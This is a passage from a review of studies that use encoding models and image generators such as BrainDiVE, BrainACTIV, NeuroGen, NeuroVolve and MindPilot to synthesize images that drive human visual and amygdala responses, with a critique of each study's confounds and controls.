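BrainDiVE's encoding model and the classifier that scored its images both learned from LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned images from the web. Stable Diffusion learned from the same family of datasets. The empty prompt gave it no category name, but captions had still influenced what it learned to draw. Agreement between the three networks may therefore partly reflect their similar training data.

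Suppose that a region responds to smooth round outlines, and that in NSD these outlines occur mostly in close-up faces. Captions mention faces far more often than outlines, so CLIP may represent faces better. The fitted weights would then point toward faces, Stable Diffusion would generate faces, and the classifier would label them as faces. All three networks would give consistent results, even though no one had tested whether the region responds to outlines without a face.

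The two CLIP networks could also make the same mistake. Some images for word-selective voxels contain glyph-like shapes instead of readable words, and the classifier's prompts for the word category include "a photo of glyphs". If both networks treat such shapes as text, the images will score well even if the brain region doesn't respond to them as it does to words.

The results are still informative because the weights come from brain recordings. If the responses to NSD contained no category information, the images generated for place-selective voxels would not have been labelled as places 97% of the time. It is still unclear whether the region is driven by the category itself or by something that usually accompanies it.

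Several controls would help to separate these possibilities:

- Replace the encoding model with one whose features come from images without captions. If the images change, CLIP's features influenced the original result.
- Fit the encoding model after shuffling which response belongs to which photograph. If the pictures still fall neatly into categories, the neatness comes from CLIP and the generator.
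- Score the pictures with people who do not know the target region, or with a classifier that never learned from captions. The human ratings in the original study covered FFA, OFA and the proposed subdivisions, but not the five-category test.
- Test the encoding model on images that break the usual associations, such as round outlines without faces.

*Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (Adeli, Sun and Kriegeskorte, 2025) replaced BrainDiVE's encoding model with a new one. Of the 200 images generated for each group of regions, the five with the highest predicted responses matched the categories those regions are known to prefer. The original result therefore does not depend on one encoding model, but the generator was trained on captioned images, and the new encoding model was used both to guide the images and to rank them.

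For the last control, *A 7T fMRI dataset synthetic images* (Gifford, 2025) describes recordings from the same eight people viewing 284 controlled synthetic images. Results from a wider set of experiments suggest that this test is hard to pass. An abstract in the Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* (2026) reports that 126 encoding models of face, place and body regions did not predict responses to synthetic images. One CLIP model consistently ranked high at predicting brain responses but reproduced none of the established findings specific to the extrastriate body area (EBA), a body-selective region.

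### Changing a real photograph with BrainACTIV

BrainDiVE starts each image from new random noise, so two images for the same region differ in many incidental ways. *BrainACTIV* (García Cerdas, Sartzetaki et al., 2025) instead starts from a real photograph and changes it to raise or lower the region's predicted response. The original photograph serves as a baseline, and features that repeatedly appear or disappear are candidates for what drives the region.

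The method first fits a linear model to predict the region's mean response in NSD from CLIP vectors. The model's weights w give two target directions, w for raising the response and −w for lowering it. A fitted direction may not resemble the CLIP vector of any real picture, so the method replaces each target with a weighted average of the CLIP vectors of 400,000 web images, giving the most weight to those closest to the target.

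Next they rotate the photograph's vector z toward the target vector z*, scaled to the same length:

z(s) = [sin((1 − s)θ) / sin θ] · z + [sin(sθ) / sin θ] · z*.

Here θ is the angle between the two vectors. At s = 0 the vector is unchanged, and at s = 1 it reaches the target. The rotated vector is the image prompt for Stable Diffusion, which starts from a partly noised copy of the photograph to preserve its layout. Unlike BrainDiVE, this method uses no gradient from the encoding model during denoising.

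García Cerdas and colleagues tested six regions. For each person and region, they chose 120 photographs with measured responses close to average, covering wild animals, birds, vehicles, sports, food and furniture. The target vectors came only from the other people's data. The altered images stayed fairly close to the originals, with average LPIPS distances of 0.24 to 0.31, compared with 0.55 for random pairs of photographs.

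They checked the predicted responses with two other encoding models that do not use CLIP. One uses features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions, and the other learned its features from the brain responses. Both models' predictions rose and fell as intended in all six regions. This is good evidence that the changes did not merely exploit CLIP, though all the models were trained on NSD and may share errors from its photographs.

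The analysis of how the images changed is more circular, because García Cerdas and colleagues measured the presence of 16 categories by similarity in CLIP's vector space, the same space in which they had moved each photograph toward the target. Images meant to excite FFA gained faces, those for EBA gained body parts, and those for three place-selective regions gained buildings and rooms. These changes agree with earlier research. Images meant to lower the response of the retrosplenial cortex, one of the place-selective regions, gained food, which García Cerdas and colleagues believe is a new finding.

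The collection of web images can also add features that don't reflect a region's preferences. Images for a word-selective region gained tools and food as well as text, which might mean that the region prefers text on small objects. But García Cerdas and colleagues warn that if a region prefers small things, and most small things in the collection are food, the images will gain food.

The researchers also tried the method on V1 to V4 in one person. The predicted responses changed as intended, but the pictures changed mainly in meaning. Light bulbs and clutter appeared for V1, and colourful objects for V4. V1 cells are tuned to the orientation of edges, so a light bulb is a poor description of what they prefer. The bulb probably contains contrast or edges that excite V1, and CLIP can only add these by adding an object. The same problem could affect higher regions, where it would be harder to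 notice because researchers have no independent account of the tuning.

### Searching the whole cortex in silico

Most of this work targets previously identified regions. *In Silico Mapping of Visual Categorical Selectivity Across the Whole Brain* (Hwang, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) looks for selectivity elsewhere. It divides the cortex into 1,000 parcels and fits an encoding model for each of the four NSD participants with complete data.

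The model divides an image into patches and uses DINOv2 to extract features from each. Each parcel has its own learned query, which determines how much each patch contributes to the prediction for that parcel. Across the brain, the model's predictions had a noise-corrected correlation of 0.43 to 0.48 with measured responses, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for a linear model that used one feature vector for the whole image.

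Hwang and colleagues then selected about 180 parcels per person that lay outside the known visual regions and had relatively reliable, predictable responses. They generated 400 images for each parcel with BrainDiVE, then used the encoding model to rank them and to select the best images from ImageNet. The top images seemed to show skateboarding for one parcel and a child eating for another. For all four participants, a third parcel's top images showed hands using tools.

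As a check, they generated images for known regions, including V1, V2, V4 and FFA. V1's images were cluttered and full of dense texture, while FFA's were nearly all close-up faces. The share of fine detail fell steadily from V1 to FFA. These results fit what is known about early visual areas better than BrainACTIV's light bulbs do. The results for face regions show that a model without caption-trained features can also guide BrainDiVE to faces.

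To test the new candidates, Hwang and colleagues averaged the CLIP vectors of a parcel's top 32 images and used the average as a label. They then ranked held-out NSD photographs by similarity to the label and compared this ranking with the measured responses. As a baseline, they made labels from the 32 training photographs that had evoked the strongest measured responses. The table combines the results for the four people.

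| Source of the 32 images | Parcels ranked better than chance | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with the strongest measured responses | 604 of 744 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet, chosen by the encoding model | 586 of 744 | 0.15 |
| BrainDiVE | 600 of 744 | 0.16 |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the labels from their encoding model generally outperform the baseline, but the combined results are nearly identical. The labels do contain information about most parcels. The correlations are low, although Hwang and colleagues report similar values for well-established place regions. The test also has few photographs for evaluating labels that describe things rare in NSD, so it cannot establish the search's main promised advantage, finding preferences for things the person never saw in the scanner.

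The content of NSD's photographs may also influence the candidates. Hwang and colleagues listed the 20 parcels, five per person, that their labels described best, and asked GPT-4o to caption the top ImageNet images for each. For 13 of these parcels, the captions mainly name sports. The parcels may really prefer bodies in action, or sports scenes may be common enough in NSD for the model to learn them well, since the photographs come from a collection whose object labels include ten kinds of sports equipment. Hwang and colleagues raise the same concern about a parcel that appeared to prefer zebras, which are over-represented in NSD. They have not tested the synthesized images in new scans.

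### What pooling neurons into a voxel hides

These methods average over many voxels, and each voxel already pools many neurons, so even a perfect encoding model would predict only the combined signal. Very different populations of neurons can produce the same combined signal, and a search would then produce the same image for each.

If half the neurons in a voxel responded to faces and the other half to text, an image containing both would excite the voxel most. The search would find the same image if every neuron responded only to faces and text together. We therefore cannot tell from the image whether single neurons combine the two features or separate neurons respond to each.

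Averaging can also hide the responses of a small group of highly selective neurons. Suppose that 1% of the neurons fire 50 extra spikes to image X and none to image Y, while the other 99% fire one extra spike to Y and none to X. The average response is 0.5 extra spikes for X and 0.99 for Y. If the fMRI signal follows this average, the search will produce Y, although no neuron responds strongly to it.

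The images for V1 may show the effect of pooling. A parcel contains cells that prefer edges of many orientations at many positions. Dense texture across the whole picture can excite many of them at once, even if it is far from the best image for any one cell.

Averaging across voxels similarly hides differences between them. In BrainDiVE, the image depends only on the average weight vector w̄, so a region whose voxels all have weights close to w̄ will produce the same images as one whose voxels have weights that point in many directions but have the same average. Researchers can check for this by examining voxels individually, as Luo and colleagues did when they looked for clusters, but they cannot separate the neurons within a voxel.

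The fMRI signal is also too slow to show the order of responses. In macaque posterior IT, the difference in firing between DeePSim and BigGAN images reversed within about a tenth of a second. fMRI would merge the early and late responses into one number.

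## Measured human responses to synthesized images

Several groups have recorded how people's brains respond to synthesized images. The conclusions these recordings support depend on the control images. If a synthetic face excites FFA more than an average photograph does, that mostly confirms that FFA responds to faces. A comparison with the photographs that the same encoding model ranks highest is more informative.

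### How NeuroGen makes an image

Gu, Jamison and colleagues made both comparisons in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* (2023), using NeuroGen, the BigGAN-based method. They averaged the encoding models of the eight people in NSD to get a group model that predicts a region's mean response from AlexNet features.

NeuroGen generates 100 random images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and picks the classes with the highest average predicted response. It then keeps the class fixed and adjusts BigGAN's noise vector, the part of its input that sets details such as pose, to raise the prediction further.

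NeuroGen chooses the image class first, which limits what its search can find. If a region responds most to something outside the 1,000 classes, or to two objects together, NeuroGen can only generate images from the nearest single class. Gu and colleagues give the example of a zebra riding a bicycle, which a more flexible generator could produce. The macaque searches with BigGAN were less constrained because they could move between classes.

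Ranking classes by their average can also discard the class that contains the best image. Suppose the predicted responses to class A have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and those to class B have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. NeuroGen would rank class A higher. But if the responses in each class are normally distributed, the best of 100 images scores about 1.25 in class A and 2.05 in class B.

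Every image starts from an object class, so it will usually look like a recognizable object whatever the region responds to. This resemblance is therefore weak evidence that the region is tuned to objects.

### Synthetic images against the best photographs

Gu and colleagues scanned six new participants while they viewed 480 images. The targets were FFA1 (the rear part of FFA), the body-selective EBA, and VWFA1 (part of a word-selective region). For each target, the participants saw 40 synthetic images with the highest predicted responses, 40 with predicted responses close to average, and 80 photographs that the group model had selected from 72,000 by the same two criteria.

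Images with high predicted responses, both synthetic and natural, evoked significantly stronger responses than the average images in all three targets. The synthetic images and the best photographs did not differ significantly in FFA1 or EBA, but the photographs evoked a stronger response in VWFA1.

The generator probably explains the result for words. BigGAN generated objects that usually carry text, such as bottles, watches and speedometers, but the text was unreadable. The selected photographs included road signs with clear lettering.

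Synthetic images evoked stronger responses than the best photographs in two regions that were not targets, a face area in the anterior temporal lobe and a body area in the fusiform gyrus. The photographs evoked stronger responses in another face area and a second word area.

Gu and colleagues also found that high-prediction images had a larger advantage over average ones where the encoding model was more accurate. They conclude that better models would give more control over brain activity. This is plausible, but the correlation arises partly because they measured accuracy on the same images. If high-prediction images evoke stronger responses than average ones, the predictions will correlate better with the responses. Participants with less noisy scans will also tend to score higher on both measures.

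### The scanner test of BrainDiVE

BrainDiVE guides a diffusion model with an encoding model, so it does not have to choose an ImageNet class. Henderson and colleagues tested its images in 12 new participants. Their 2026 preprint, *Diffusion-based stimulus optimization reveals functional organization across higher visual cortex*, reports that the images evoked strong responses in the targeted regions and significantly greater category selectivity than natural images did. Because the images were not made for these participants, the result also suggests that the preferences the images capture are shared across people.

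Selectivity can increase because the response to other categories falls, even if the response to the preferred category stays the same. Suppose a face region's response is 2.0 to photographs of faces and 1.0 to photographs from other categories. If synthetic faces also evoke 2.0 but synthetic images of other categories evoke only 0.5, the difference grows from 1.0 to 1.5. This could happen because photographs of places or food often include people, while images generated for a place or food region may not.

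The preprint also reports that the images exaggerate particular low-level and mid-level image statistics. Henderson and colleagues suggest that category-selective regions are tuned to continuous directions in a space of visual features. But the diffusion model may produce these statistics because they usually accompany the category. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by changing a statistic, such as the amount of curvature, while keeping the category the same.

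Henderson and colleagues also activated OFA and FFA differentially, even though both respond to faces. The most convincing form of this result is a crossover, in which each region responds more to the images synthesized for it than to those synthesized for the other. A difference only in the size of the response would be weaker evidence, because if the FFA images were more engaging, they might raise the response in both regions but raise it more in FFA.

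A difference between the regions would support the earlier prediction that OFA and FFA represent different aspects of faces, but would not show what those aspects are. In the original BrainDiVE study, the images for the two regions differed in several ways, such as how photorealistic the faces were, and any of these could affect the responses.

### Activation maximization without a generator

Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) used no generator in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*. Their encoding model predicts each voxel's response by linear regression from about 78,000 features, drawn from 21 layers of Inception V3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They fitted the model to fMRI responses to two hours of film clips.

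The search runs 2,500 steps of gradient ascent on the image itself. To suppress pixel noise, it adjusts the image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels. It also crops, rotates and rescales the image slightly at each step.

Shinkle and Lescroart did not simply maximize a region's predicted response. They standardized each region's regression weights to get a vector z, subtracted the average z̄ of the five target regions, and maximized

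s(x) = (z − z̄) · φ(x) / ‖z − z̄‖,

where φ(x) is the list of features for image x. If a feature has the same standardized weight in all five regions, it adds nothing to s. The search therefore finds what distinguishes a region from the other four, which may not be what excites it most.

Two participants viewed images optimized for five whole regions: V3, the object-selective lateral occipital area (LO), FFA, EBA and the scene-selective retrosplenial cortex (RSC). For each region, the controls were the images optimized for the other regions. In both participants, four of the five regions responded most to the images optimized for them. The difference was significant in EBA, FFA and RSC for one participant, but only in FFA for the other.

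These results indicate that a learned generator is not needed to produce images that selectively excite a region such as FFA. They don't show whether a generator would produce a stronger response, because participants did not see comparable images from one. The controls also did not include the best photographs.

These images also reflect learned influences. Inception V3 learned its features from ImageNet, and images for face-selective regions contain recognizable eyes and mouths. But the search is not limited to images that a generator can produce, which is useful when the location of a feature matters. For voxels in the upper part of V2 in the left hemisphere, the search produced a high-contrast patch in the lower right of the image, as the known map of V2 predicts. BigGAN might struggle to produce such an image because its objects are centred.

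Shinkle and Lescroart also found that the images synthesized for voxels just behind a known place area were body-like. They regard these voxels as a new candidate for body selectivity that still needs to be tested, since the scanner experiment used only images synthesized for whole regions.

### Images for one person or for a group

People's brains respond differently to the same images, so an image made for one person might excite that person's brain more than a group image would. Gu and colleagues tested this in a second session with the same six participants. They modeled each participant's FFA1 as a weighted sum of the eight NSD models, fitting the weights to 384 image responses from the first session.

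Each participant then saw 128 images, half synthetic and half natural, with high predicted responses in FFA1. Some came from the participant's own model, some from other participants' models and some from the group model. The table gives the differences in normalized response for the synthetic images, with the face areas ordered from the back of the brain to the front. An asterisk marks differences that were significant after correction for multiple tests.

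| Face area | Own images minus group images | Own images minus other people's |
|---|---|---|
| OFA | −0.016 | 0.019 |
| FFA1 (the target) | −0.002 | 0.074 |
| FFA2 | 0.076 | 0.112* |
| Medial temporal | 0.214* | 0.179* |
| Anterior temporal | 0.122 | 0.134* |

Personalization had no significant effect in FFA1, the region whose response the search had maximized, but it helped in areas farther forward. Selecting photographs for each person did not help in any area, and in one area the group's photographs evoked a significantly stronger response.

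Gu and colleagues suggest that people may differ more in the later face areas, which are involved in recognizing individuals. This could explain why the images' effects were more specific to each person there, but it is harder to explain why a model fitted to FFA1 would capture those differences without improving the response in FFA1 itself.

Personalization may fail partly because a personal model is fit to much less data. Suppose that 80% of the variance in a person's true responses is shared with other people and 20% is individual. A perfect model of the shared part would leave 20% of the variance unexplained, so a personal model of both parts would do worse if its error variance were more than 20% of the variance of the true responses. Gu and colleagues' personal models were also restricted to combinations of the eight NSD models, so they could not represent a preference that none of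 those models captured.

Shinkle and Lescroart's images also transferred between people. They optimized images for the average predicted response of four people and showed them to four others. V3, EBA and FFA responded significantly more to their own images than to those made for other regions. RSC showed the same pattern, but the difference was not significant. The responses were about as large as those in the two-person test, so optimizing images for a group did not obviously weaken them. A direct comparison would require showing each participant both personal and group images in the same session.

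Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroVolve*, again examined individual differences, using a different search method. NeuroVolve represents an image as 16 vectors of 768 numbers each, which can condition a diffusion model. An encoding model predicts brain responses directly from these vectors, and gradient ascent adjusts the vectors to raise the predicted response. The diffusion model then turns the adjusted vectors into an image. This takes less computation than passing a gradient through the diffusion model at every step, but the final image may lose the features that raised the prediction. Chen and colleagues therefore check the images with a second encoding model, which uses CLIP.

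For each of the eight people in NSD, images were generated from the same 1,000 photographs, and the 50 with the highest responses predicted by the second model were kept. In all six regions tested, images made for the same person were more alike than images made for different people. For FFA, some people's images emphasized young children, while another's mostly showed groups of adults.

These differences may partly reflect noise. Both of a person's encoding models were trained on the same scans, so a chance pattern in the data could influence both the images and their scores. As a check, Chen and colleagues tested whether people with similar synthetic images also had similar top-ranked photographs. The correlation was 0.80 for FFA and 0.62 for EBA, but not significant for the place, word or V4 regions. When they ranked the photographs by measured responses, which are noisier, it was significant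 only for FFA. Testing whether these images activate the target region more strongly in their intended person than in anyone else would require new scans of the same eight people.

### Images for the amygdala

The amygdala is a cluster of nuclei deep in the temporal lobe that is involved in emotion, motivation and learning. It receives visual signals, mostly from the ventral stream, but it is not primarily a visual region.

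Jang and Kragel (2025), in *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, synthesized images for the amygdala entirely in silico. They fitted encoding models to the fMRI responses of 20 people who had watched the film *500 Days of Summer*. The models used features from EmoNet, a version of AlexNet trained to sort scenes into 20 emotion categories. An evolutionary algorithm then searched a generator trained on ImageNet for images that maximized the predicted response of the amygdala or one of its parts.

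A classifier could tell apart most of the images synthesized for different parts of the amygdala. In the models, three of the four parts responded significantly more to their own images. But the average correlation between predicted and measured amygdala responses was only about 0.05, compared with 0.22 for early visual cortex. This was reliably above zero, so the models captured some real signal, but they explained well under 1% of the variance. A search for images that maximize the predicted response could therefore easily exploit the models' errors.

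Jang and Kragel also gave the models standard sets of emotional photographs. The predicted amygdala response increased with valence (how pleasant people rated an image) but not with arousal (how intense they found it). The visual cortex model had an even stronger association with valence, so the amygdala model is not a specific detector of pleasantness. The predicted amygdala response was also higher for photographs with more fine detail.

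Chen and colleagues later measured amygdala responses to NeuroVolve's images. They scanned seven new people and excluded one who moved too much. The images came from the average of the eight NSD models and so were not personalized. There were five sets of 65 images:

- photographs with the highest, the lowest and the closest-to-zero predicted responses;
- synthetic images that started from the near-zero photographs and were optimized for a high response;
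- synthetic images with the same starting points, optimized for a low response.

To keep the synthetic images varied, Chen and colleagues took each one from the first point in the search where the second encoding model's predicted change reached 95% of its maximum. Each participant saw all 325 images twice. The table gives the main comparisons after correction for multiple tests.

| Images compared | Difference in amygdala response | p-value |
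|---|---|---|
| High photographs, near-zero photographs | High photographs evoked more | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Low photographs, near-zero photographs | Low photographs evoked less | 0.002 |
| High synthetic, near-zero photographs | High synthetic evoked more | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Low synthetic, near-zero photographs | Not significant | 0.088 |
| High synthetic, high photographs | Not significant | 0.87 |
| Low synthetic, low photographs | Not significant | 0.74 |

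NeuroVolve turned photographs with a near-zero predicted response into images that raised the amygdala's response, but the best photographs raised it about as much. The evidence that NeuroVolve can lower the response is weaker.

Chen and colleagues averaged the responses of the six participants and tested for differences across images. This supports a claim about other images of the same kinds, but six people are few for a claim about people in general. Gu and colleagues' analysis instead allowed for variation between people but not between images, and they warn that the results may not extend to other images.

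Both studies also showed images in blocks, each containing images from a single condition. If a participant became more alert during a block, the responses to all its images would rise together. The 65 images in a set may then provide less independent evidence than the p-value calculations assume, unless the images were grouped differently for each participant.

### Visual features, emotion and attention

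Most of the images synthesized to produce a high amygdala response showed faces with strong expressions, such as smiles with visible teeth. Most of those synthesized to produce a low response showed buildings and vehicles without people. The amygdala could be responding to the shape of a smile, to its emotional meaning or to the extra attention people give to faces. In each case, an encoding model could learn to predict the response from the image, and a search could produce the same face.

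In a simple model, the measured response to image x is

r(x) = a(x) · v(x) + m(x).

Here v(x) is the response to visual features, a(x) is a gain that depends on attention, and m(x) is the response to the image's meaning for the viewer. Visual feature selectivity concerns v, but a search for the highest r can raise any of the three. A more interesting image could increase a region's response without containing more of the region's preferred feature.

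The amygdala images seem to have had broad effects across the brain. Of the 378 regions Chen and colleagues compared, 63 changed significantly and in the same direction for both the high photographs and the high synthetic images. These included frontal and parietal regions outside the visual system. Attention, emotion or the presence of people in the images could cause such a widespread change, so the amygdala's response is not evidence that the images matched a preference specific to it.

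Some differences between responses to synthetic images and photographs probably come from the generator. Synthetic images meant to raise the amygdala's response and those meant to lower it both evoked more activity than photographs in V4 and neighbouring areas. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the synthetic images' visual properties, such as bright colours and textures. The high synthetic images also evoked more activity than the high photographs in parts of the prefrontal cortex, perhaps because people had to work harder to make sense of slightly unnatural pictures.

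The anterior temporal face area was the only face area that responded more to synthetic images than to the best photographs in both sessions. Gu and colleagues raise a similar possibility here, that the synthetic faces may have been novel and drawn more attention. If so, the stronger response would reflect flaws in the generator's faces rather than a better match to the area's tuning.

Participants in both studies had to press a button when an image repeated. This task encourages them to keep looking, but it does not equalize attention across images. An experimenter could give participants a demanding task at the centre of the screen and check whether the difference between images remains. To separate emotional meaning from visual features, the experimenter could pair a neutral pattern with a reward or a mild shock. The pattern's visual features would stay the same, so they could not explain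 a change in the response to it, although a change in attention might.

### MindPilot: steering images with EEG

The fMRI studies optimized every image before the scan. Gu and colleagues note that updating images during a scan would be difficult. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through scalp electrodes, is fast enough for images to be updated during the recording, but each electrode combines signals from large areas of the brain.

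Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MindPilot*, used EEG to steer a diffusion model. Their method does not look for the strongest response. It looks for an image that evokes a chosen pattern of EEG:

u* = argmax cos(E(g(u)), y).

Here g(u) is the EEG evoked by image u, E is a network that extracts features from that EEG, and y contains the features of the target EEG. The cosine measures the similarity between the two sets of features.

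No gradient is available through a person's brain, so MindPilot estimates one from the images already tested. It represents each image by its CLIP vector z and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a new image's score from the scores of similar images:

ŝ(z) = k(z)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹s.

The vector s holds the scores so far, k(z) measures how similar z is to each tested image, and K contains the similarities between the tested images. The constant λ keeps the model from fitting noisy scores exactly. Unlike the brain, ŝ has a gradient, which MindPilot uses to choose a slightly better target vector. It then steers the diffusion model toward that vector. MindPilot also mixes the vectors of high-scoring images, as a genetic algorithm does, and adds unused photographs.

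Most of the tests were simulations. Li and colleagues trained networks to predict the EEG of ten people from images and used the predictions in place of recorded EEG. The predictions correlated with real EEG at about 0.28 to 0.34, compared with a noise ceiling of about 0.39. With one of the networks, the average similarity to the target rose from 0.60 for random images to 0.74 in the first round and 0.85 in the best round. Because the best round was picked afterwards, 0.85 is somewhat higher than a typical final round would give. The same network supplied the feedback and the final score, so the simulation tests the search procedure but not whether the images would evoke the target pattern in a person.

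Li and colleagues then ran a live loop with ten new participants. Each memorized a target image for one minute, then viewed a series of images for five seconds each while their EEG guided the choice of the next ones. Participants also rated how similar each image was to the target, but these ratings did not affect the search. The ratings rose over ten steps, and the similarity scores from the EEG correlated with them. This correlation comes from only six participants, because Li and colleagues excluded four for poor data quality, without reporting a numerical threshold.

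The live result is encouraging, but the EEG signal may not have reflected visual features. Participants knew the target and were judging each image against it, so their EEG could have reflected recognition of a match. The live processing also skipped the usual removal of eye-movement and muscle signals, and people are likely to move their eyes during a five-second view. An experimenter could test whether the EEG was steering the images by running the same search with feedback recorded from another participant and checking whether the ratings still rise.

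In a separate live experiment meant to make participants feel more positive, their average rating of how happy the images made them feel rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. These ratings guided the search without EEG, so the improvement is not evidence that brain signals can steer an image generator.
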